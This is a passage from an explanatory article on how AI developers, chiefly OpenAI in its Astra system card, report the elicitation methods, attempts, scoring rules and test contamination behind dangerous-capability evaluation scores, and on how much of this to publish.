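- Work through the prompting techniques that might improve performance.
- Report failed techniques as well as successful ones, in a consistent format.

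The last step would add the most to a system card. OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of elicitation methods for Astra, including scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but doesn't list them for each test. Readers can't tell from a final score alone whether scores were still rising as the developer tried more methods. If ten scaffolds had all given about the same score, readers would have some reason to believe that an eleventh would too, but if the score had risen with each one, they would expect it to keep rising.

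AISI wrote the checklist for its own teams and treats the more intuitive parts, such as prompt design, as norms that will change with experience. It would be hard to turn these norms into requirements that a regulator could check, but much easier to do so for the number of attempts, the token cap and the scoring rule.

### How much to publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI withheld which products Astra attacked and how the attacks worked, because the flaws may not have been fixed yet. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks out of the public card, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. A prompt or scaffold that greatly improves a model's hacking could also help attackers.

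Publishing a test can also spoil it by exposing models to its contents. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific never published their 60 questions, so OpenAI can be confident that no model has been exposed to them. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA comes from a public dataset, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models might have been exposed to online discussion of it.

Cost is a weaker objection. A developer can report the settings of attempts it has already run at almost no cost, although running 1,000 attempts at a long task or repeating a whole test with several scaffolds is expensive.

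Open methods also help people find mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, did not reliably identify which part of the code had caused a failure. OpenAI built a better grader and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores because the original tests had been misconfigured.

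Most of the missing information isn't dangerous. An attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that a biology score is the average of three answers, that all 30 attempts at a network failed, or that a test stopped at a certain number of tokens. If a detail is hazardous, a developer can show it to an outside tester and publish the tester's judgement of whether the elicitation was adequate, along with how much time and access the tester had.
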